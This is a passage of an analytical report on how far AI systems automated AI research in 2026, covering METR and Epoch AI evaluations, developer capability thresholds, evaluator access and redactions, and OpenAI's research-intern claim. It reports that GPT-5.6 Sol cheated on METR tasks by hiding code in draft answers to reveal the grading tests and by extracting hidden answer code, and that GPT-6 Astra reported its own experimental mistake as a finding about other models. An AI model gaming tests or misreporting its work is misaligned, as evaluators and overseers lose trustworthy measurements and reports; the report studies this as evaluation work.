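Cheating caused an even bigger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task it hid code in its draft answers to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark them. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR worked out Sol's horizon in three ways:

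| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ so much partly because Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model's ability. Excluding those attempts leaves no data on these tasks. METR's usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to know how much honest work an agent will deliver, but it could underestimate the model's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks properly if it had found no way to cheat.

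METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and scores on other benchmarks that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so this conclusion was less independent than a successful measurement would have been.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with a wider set of tasks, including some that would take people far longer than the original ones. Time horizons on the original tasks had doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities have continued to grow exponentially.

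The models did much worse on two new tasks that required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. METR's staff design evaluations themselves, so they should be able to recognise a good one. But judging how badly the models did also requires knowing how many first proposals from people the same staff would reject.

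Longer tasks should make strong models easier to tell apart, but they take a lot of skilled work to calibrate. Timing five people on a 100-hour task takes 500 hours, and some of the five may not finish.

### Doing Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI also tests models on work its staff do regularly, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

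That doesn't mean AI could do 65% of Epoch AI's work, because the organisation would have rejected or revised everything the models produced. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that mattered most. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens (the units of text that models produce), and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the write-up would have believed something false, which is worse than having an unfinished experiment.

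Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult but holds down the average. Adding one perfect score to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to about 68%. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay well below 100% while AI takes over more of the work. The number of removed tasks might be a better measure of automation.

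In November Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks involving graphics and articles. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. This is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't yet make a model a satisfactory replacement for Epoch AI's staff. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because such tasks are only a small part of an AI laboratory's work, and other employers may have different standards.

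### More realism, fewer cases

The tests differ greatly in how closely they resemble research and how many cases they cover.

| Test | Realism | Sample | Main costs | Could the model have learned the answer in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | A whole project, but with a clear score to improve | One human method; two models that hadn't seen it | 3,000 GPU-hours per model, plus checking | Not the first two models, but probably the newer ones |
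| Shadow evaluations | Open questions from real papers | Two papers, one of them attempted again with a second model | $3,000 in credits per run, GPUs, expert reviews and over 100 hours of reading logs | No, because the papers were unpublished |
| Time horizon before the November update | Self-contained tasks with automatic scoring | Over a hundred tasks, with six runs each | Paid human attempts, and at least one to two weeks per model | Less likely for private tasks, but Sol found hidden answers during the test |
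| Epoch AI's workplace test | Real office tasks that require context and tools | 11 tasks and six models in October | Staff time to prepare and grade the work | Possibly, since Epoch AI publishes much of its work |

Two rejections are too few to establish that agents nearly always fail. An agent that could write an acceptable paper for 30% of research questions would still fail on both of two randomly chosen questions 49% of the time. The logs are more informative than the grades here because they show how the agents failed, and the same faults appeared with a different model and scaffold.

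### Too harsh or too generous?

The tests of whole projects probably understate what a developer could get from its models. A developer could run fifty agents on a question and continue with the most promising one, much as Astra solved more of the Erdős problems with further attempts. But a good paper is harder to identify than a correct proof, because someone has to read all fifty papers, whereas a computer can check a proof in Lean. If the agents exaggerate the way Sol and Fable 5 did, finding the good paper could take longer than doing the research.

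Better tools might help too, given how much OpenAI's own settings raised its scores on ARC-AGI-3. The agents in the shadow evaluations left half of their credits unspent, and it seems a better scaffold could fix that. Models also improve faster than researchers can publish. Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all have successors, and Owen and Bye think current models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. Still, the newest models also failed the November workplace test.

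People would also supervise the agents in a real laboratory. A supervisor who checked the work after the first day of a shadow evaluation could have told the agent to return to its more ambitious idea and use better data. In METR's pilot trial, people worked much faster with Fable 5 than with an older model, but Fable 5 made no progress on its own in InnovationEval, so a model can evidently be a useful assistant and still be a poor independent researcher.

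The argument that tests overstate ability applies mainly to the time horizon, which relies on tidy tasks and automatic scoring. METR itself found that performance drops substantially when people judge an agent's work as a whole. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects at once in a million-line codebase, with no clear criterion for success. Coordinating the projects is closer to what a senior researcher does, and much harder to turn into a test.

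Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, and the companies' tasks and definitions of success differ from METR's. But an error in the human completion times as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered would explain only a small part of a 33-fold difference, so much of the gap probably comes from the messiness of real work.

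The tests of whole projects are also easier than independent research because people choose the question. Epoch AI decided that a new training method was worth looking for and supplied a strong method to start from. In the shadow evaluations, the authors already knew that their question could support a paper. An agent working alone in a laboratory would have to find such questions itself. METR's request for new evaluations came closest to testing this, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

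## What can evaluators learn when a developer lets them in?

Tests set by outsiders can measure how well a model handles a research task, but not how much a laboratory's models speed up its work. That evidence is in the laboratory's own records, such as the scores of models it hasn't released. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of these records. Anthropic had to study the question anyway, because its safety policy contains a threshold for the automation of AI research.

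### Thresholds for AI research

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. It resembles a milestone, but reaching it brings obligations. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, if a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A developer that wants to announce an automated researcher therefore also has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold.

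| Developer | Threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research | Met, based on expected future models (November 2026) |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Not reached by the GPT-5.6 models (July 2026) |
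| OpenAI, Critical | AI fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Not reached by the GPT-5.6 models (July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |

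OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. Anthropic's threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", took effect in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it.

All of these thresholds leave room for judgement. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially", so two fair judges could disagree about whether a 50% speed-up counts. Anthropic gives a number, but its threshold also covers progress that the company expects, so Anthropic can cross it before any model has shown the ability. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimates a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing either of its thresholds before the end of 2027.

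Anthropic did this on 10 November 2026. In an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, it reported that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than its observations of current models. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

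Developers have an incentive to deny crossing a threshold, but Anthropic's announcement was in a prospectus, which is written for investors. Investors may be pleased to hear that research is speeding up, and they can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches High for self-improvement. METR's published view supports only part of this. In June, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach Critical, a much higher bar, but gave no verdict on High. An outside evaluator would want to examine evidence such as the weeks that Sol reportedly saved OpenAI's researchers on one project, though this doesn't show that every researcher has gained the equivalent of a good assistant.

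### A survey of sixteen people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that the model couldn't automate AI research because it couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and it treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were already too easy for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's argument therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

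The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, the results would have looked the same as if they had all thought it was zero. A 40% chance is far too high to support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one.

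METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up with just five people could correct mistakes in only one direction, because nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question and answered too low.

Employees could also tell from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether a stricter safety level applied. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could nudge people towards low answers. It also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, given how wrong the developers in its own trial had been about their speed.

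METR's most important objection was to the argument itself, because AI might make research dangerously fast even if Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate it. For example, AI systems could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people kept choosing the direction. Everyone in the survey could then truthfully answer that AI couldn't replace a researcher, even though progress had sped up enormously.

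METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for other reasons. Its own evaluations suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. If a company uses a model only internally, there will be no public experience to draw on, so the company's own evidence will need to be much better.

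By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. METR also read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed "plausible".

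METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is less than two, so the public statement was accurate, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

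### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research acceleration, published on 5 November 2026, went much further than a review of Anthropic's reports. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave them its forecasts of a future model's results, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

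Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and it was uncertain how far the estimate applied to broader abilities.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

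| Analysis | Recent speed, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Combining benchmarks in this way requires an assumption about how difficult their tasks are. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than METR assumed, a model can gain many points through a fairly small improvement, and the acceleration is only partly real. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about task difficulty.

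METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later increase, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less closely than other companies do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

The scores of unreleased models were some of the most useful information METR got from its access. These scores continue the faster trend, which makes it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one large jump when it introduced Mythos, its largest type of model, and otherwise kept improving at the old rate. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue this. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

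Readers can check this part of the argument to a limited extent. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's published graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fitted well if progress had also become about 1.63 times as fast. That acceleration is smaller than METR's main estimate but within its confidence interval.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought other factors besides AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, though Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on the share.

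One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Overall progress also speeds up less than researchers' own work does, because experiments still need computing power.

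METR also reported that, although researchers had seen "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. The recent acceleration therefore seems to have come mostly from people working with AI.

AI's share of the speed-up matters for Anthropic's threshold. If AI and other causes each multiply the rate of progress, then AI's part of a doubling, at 80%, is

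> 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Other causes account for the remaining factor of about 1.15. Using METR's estimates, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times. If the total acceleration were really 1.3 times, AI's part would be about 1.2 times, and if it were 3 times, about 2.4 times.

In Cotra's summary, Anthropic's threshold requires overall progress to double and AI to be a plausible explanation. AI alone may not have doubled the pace of progress, but the threshold doesn't seem to require that. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. On 6 November, four days before Anthropic announced its own determination, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

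METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR's figure would be too high if Anthropic had an unusually fast period before then, and too low if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, because that would have raised the baseline.

### Who controls the published text

Evaluators usually sign a confidentiality agreement before they see private information, which gives the company some control over what they publish. With a right of approval, the company has to agree to the text before it appears. A veto lets it stop publication, while a right of redaction lets it remove only particular information. Evaluators can also negotiate the right to disclose that the company has made redactions, so that readers know something is missing.

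METR's terms changed considerably during 2026.

| | Anthropic's February report | GPT-5.6 Sol | Acceleration at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | May | June | November |
| Company's control | A general veto, plus redaction | Approval of the text, with a legal right to block conclusions based on private information | Redaction of any private information |
| What METR disclosed about the terms | The veto, and that it could indicate redactions | OpenAI's approval and its right to block conclusions | That Anthropic made redactions, and which findings depended on them |
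| What the company did | Made no redactions | Required no changes to METR's conclusions or tone | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had a general veto over the May review, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way. This made the veto less dangerous, because people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared. METR could not have relied on the same protection if Anthropic had demanded a small but misleading change to the text.

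METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would check the Sol evaluation only for confidential information. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions about risk, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

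METR therefore gained more formal control over its conclusions, but readers can check less of the reasoning in the November assessment than in the May review. The May review mainly criticized an argument that Anthropic had already published, and readers can see why a survey whose lowest option was "<50%" is a weak basis for ruling out a risk. The November assessment depended on measurements that Anthropic considered valuable secrets.

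### What Anthropic kept secret

METR published a table of the evidence that it could and could not discuss. It was not allowed to describe the estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, forecasts and important intermediate measurements it had seen. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the secrecy a bigger problem, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

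For example, METR found no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. This may be the most important finding for anyone trying to predict whether progress will keep speeding up, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Readers therefore can't tell whether METR had strong evidence that research would keep accelerating or just didn't see an obstacle in the data it had.

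Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

This is a good reason to keep some things secret. If METR had explained which change made Anthropic's training more efficient, competitors could have copied it, which would especially worry people who already think AI is developing too quickly. The argument is weaker for broad figures, such as the total improvement in algorithms over a year, because a rival can't reproduce a method from its effect. But a competitor might still learn from these figures that a large gain was available. Since the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, outsiders can't tell how much each motive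 mattered.

People are already relying on the conclusions. Within a week, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, partly because METR's estimate of AI's contribution was higher than they had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in their group, had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. But METR wrote that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

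That trust depends partly on METR's independence. METR takes no payment for this kind of work, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies let it use their models for free. One member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator still needs the developer to keep granting it access, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could report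 this but had no power to make Anthropic continue.

A second group of evaluators could examine the same records under the same confidentiality terms. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would learn whether another group reached the same conclusions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic to get the full assessment.

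### What the law requires

Current laws require little public disclosure about research automation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and information about new models. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which could include risks from automated research. But the act doesn't require them to measure how much AI speeds up their work, and the public has no right to see the summaries.

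The European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act. The code lists automating AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess serious risks. Signatories send their full assessments to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish more than a summary.

American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important risks to investors in their filings, though it has no special rule about AI research. Anthropic reported in such a filing that it had met its threshold. A developer that isn't selling shares to the public could reach the same conclusion without telling investors at large.

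## Did OpenAI reach its "automated research intern" goal on time?

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, which was on time for its September 2026 deadline. It also published several measurements of how far it had automated its research, though no law required it to make them. It is harder to say whether the system deserved the name, because OpenAI did not fully define "research intern" until that announcement.

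### From a job title to a definition

*Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces Altman's October 2025 post, which specified a job title, a date and an amount of hardware for the intern. Pachocki's prediction of research "on the level of a research intern", reported by The Information, added little because interns' skills vary a lot. In the same summer, an AI company might hire both an undergraduate who has never trained a model and a doctoral student with several published papers.

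The closest thing to a public criterion was task length. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that systems would "soon" do tasks that take a person days or weeks, but it didn't connect this to the intern. Pachocki made that connection in his March 2026 interview with Heaven, so OpenAI didn't invent this part of the definition after seeing its results.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | 6 September 2026 |
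|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | "Automated AI research intern" | Takes on delegated tasks | Carries out "well-defined research tasks" |
| Length of task | Not stated | A few days | Includes tasks of a few days |
| Human help | Not stated | Not stated | "Under human direction" |
| Computing power | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | Not stated | Not in the definition |
| Success rate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
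| Judge | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI, "according to our measurements" |

OpenAI left these details open, and others filled them in. S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described an intern that would work through specific research problems independently from start to finish. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* added that it would make small scientific discoveries. Neither is good evidence of what OpenAI promised, but readers who relied on them would have found the September definition disappointing.

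The definition still describes an intern reasonably well, since human interns also tend to get well-defined tasks and a supervisor. But it requires only that a system "can" carry out tasks "including" some that take a few days, so a system that succeeds at one in twenty of those longer tasks might meet it.

### What OpenAI measured by September

OpenAI's most widely repeated figure is that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who leaves four agents running for two hours adds one, whether or not the agents solve the problem.

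This figure compares agent workdays with human research days and doesn't measure productivity. Kahn treated it as a measure of output when he began his Fortune story by writing that agents produced more than three days of research output for each day that people worked. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that the figure doesn't count discoveries, successful experiments or better models. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* took it to show how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI has since repeated the figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can do with its products.

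Spending also doesn't show how long a task agents can handle. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including project managers and people who build infrastructure. The figures show that staff found agents worth using heavily, but a company could spend this much on agents that only did half-hour tasks.

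The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research. In August 2026, OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI linked this to Codex use but added that its computing power had also grown significantly, which can let people run more experiments even if their tools haven't improved.

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to classify what agents were doing. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text they produced. That share probably understates agents' part in planning, because a decision about what to study next may take far less text than the code to study it. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which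 results to pursue.

Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell. This is useful evidence because researchers had no reason to take their problems to agents instead unless the agents' answers were good enough. But it shows only that agents can do support work, which is only part of what an intern does.

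Of the September evidence, the data on completed tasks bears most directly on the definition. OpenAI reported that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Over the last six months of data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The definition allows human direction, and human interns need help too, so these interventions don't disqualify the system. But the amount of help matters. A supervisor who suggests trying another dataset is directing an intern, while one who finds the bug and rewrites the code is doing the intern's job. Counting the tasks with one or more interventions doesn't show which kind of help the agents got.

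### The November figures

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, with separate estimates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. The September spending figures in the table are calculated from the percentage increases in that article.

| | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
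|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents | About $1,480 (September) | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | About $11,200 (September) | $23,000 |

Success also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving models. An intern this uneven could still be useful if the supervisor knew which tasks to assign.

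OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Taken literally, the 40% figure means that six people with agents do about as much work as ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. But the question was hypothetical, and a smaller team would also have more computing power per person. The answers show that researchers value agents highly, but they could value a very good tool as much as an intern.

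More spending doesn't seem to have led to many more experiments. Grendel1209 (2026) observed from the charts in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. Grendel1209 thought this should make people more doubtful of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, since OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's. This justifies some doubt, but researchers may be running larger or better experiments, and limited computing power would hold down the number of experiments however good the agents were.

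### How OpenAI decided that an agent had succeeded

Nobody at OpenAI could read every session, so for the September report the company used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to sort sessions into successes and failures. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Like Anthropic's Claude judge, the classifier could miss a hidden bug, but it could also mark a session as a failure because the researcher lost interest in a good result.

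OpenAI left sessions with uncertain outcomes out of its published success rate. If a fifth of all sessions were uncertain and agents succeeded in half of the rest, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if every uncertain session failed, to 60%, if every one succeeded. The omitted sessions probably weren't typical either. It is usually much easier to tell whether an agent got a crashed program running again than whether it correctly explained a strange experimental result, so leaving out uncertain sessions tends to remove the tasks most like research.

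The time bands are estimates too. If OpenAI's estimates of how long people would need were double the true times, its results for four-to-eight-hour tasks would describe two-to-four-hour tasks, and the agents would look more capable than they were. Underestimates would make them look less capable.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and they learn from experience. Suppose a laboratory's agents only monitor training runs, with 79% success, and write serving code, with 25% success. If the tasks are evenly split, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to about 63%, even though the agents haven't improved. Monitoring is one of the uses that grew notably at OpenAI between January and August. A shift towards harder problems would lower the overall rate, as it would for Anthropic's figures.

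EconoTimes reports that OpenAI itself cautioned against treating the rise since March as purely a change in ability. OpenAI had also updated its method for the November comparison, so the new percentages aren't directly comparable with the September ones.

### Are there any figures for tasks of several days?

The definition mentions tasks of a few days, but the longest tasks with a figure in the text of OpenAI's September report are four to eight hours long. The same is true of EconoTimes' account of the November report. OpenAI also left out of its September graph of success over time any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If few researchers had given agents several days' work, this rule would have removed those longer tasks from the graph.

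There is no ready substitute from outside the company. METR considers its time horizons unreliable above 16 hours, which is less than three eight-hour working days (24 hours).

It is possible to make a rough estimate from OpenAI's shorter tasks, using the simple curve behind METR's time horizon. If agents succeed at a share *p* of tasks that take people *t* hours, the length at which they would succeed half the time is

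> *h* = *t* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Taking the middle of each band as the typical task gives these unaided horizons:

| Tasks used | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours (*t* = 3) | 0.9 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 4–8 hours (*t* = 6) | 0.9 hours | 3.2 hours |

The two bands give similar answers, which is some evidence that the curve isn't badly wrong for tasks of this length. The horizons also grew by a factor of 2.9 or 3.6 in seven months, close to the 3.4 expected from METR's recent trend of doubling every four months. So most of the improvement is probably real, although researchers' choices may have affected OpenAI's percentages.

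On the same curve, an agent would complete a 24-hour task without help about 10–12% of the time in October, compared with less than 4% in March. These estimates extend the curve to three times the length of the longest tasks in the data, so the real figures could easily be half or double. Human direction would raise the success rate, perhaps by a lot, since over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved some human direction.

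### Some tasks, most tasks, or a human's job

Whether OpenAI succeeded depends on how much a "research intern" has to do.

| What the intern must do | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Complete some tasks of a few days, with people directing it | OpenAI's statement, and rising success on shorter tasks | Probably met, on time |
| Complete most such tasks, with people directing it | No published rate for tasks of this length | Not shown |
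| Stand in for a human intern | No direct comparison with interns | Not shown |

The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's agents can do some of these tasks. Even a success rate of one in ten would be enough to make that claim true. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks on one project, and in September GPT-6 Astra solved two open Erdős problems without help. The Erdős problems are mathematics rather than AI research, but solving them makes it hard to believe that the same model could never finish a few days of well-defined AI work. OpenAI could have removed most of the remaining doubt by publishing a handful of complete multi-day projects, with a record of what the agents and people each did.

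In October, after the deadline, agents working alone were still unreliable, failing at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. Direction from a person would improve this, but OpenAI has reported nothing that shows directed agents succeed at more than half of multi-day tasks.

OpenAI never clearly promised a replacement for a human intern, and Pachocki warned at the 2025 livestream against confusing the automated researcher with a human one. Still, people reasonably expect something called an intern to do an intern's job. Over a summer, a good intern gets to know a project, notices when the plan isn't working and needs less help as time goes on. External tests of complete projects suggest that agents are weak at changing course, although those tests gave the agents much less direction than an intern would get.

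The closest survey evidence comes from Anthropic and is cited in METR (2026). In that survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought Anthropic's Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its tools. The survey doesn't settle whether OpenAI met its goal, because it concerned another company's model and an entry-level researcher usually has more responsibility than an intern. But most respondents evidently didn't think the model was close to replacing an entry-level researcher.

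OpenAI probably met the goal as worded in September 2026. The original wording, from October 2025, was untestable because the same evidence could support either a yes or a no. It would be too harsh to say that OpenAI met the goal "only under a changed definition", since nobody can show that the system fails the original one.

### How people received the claim

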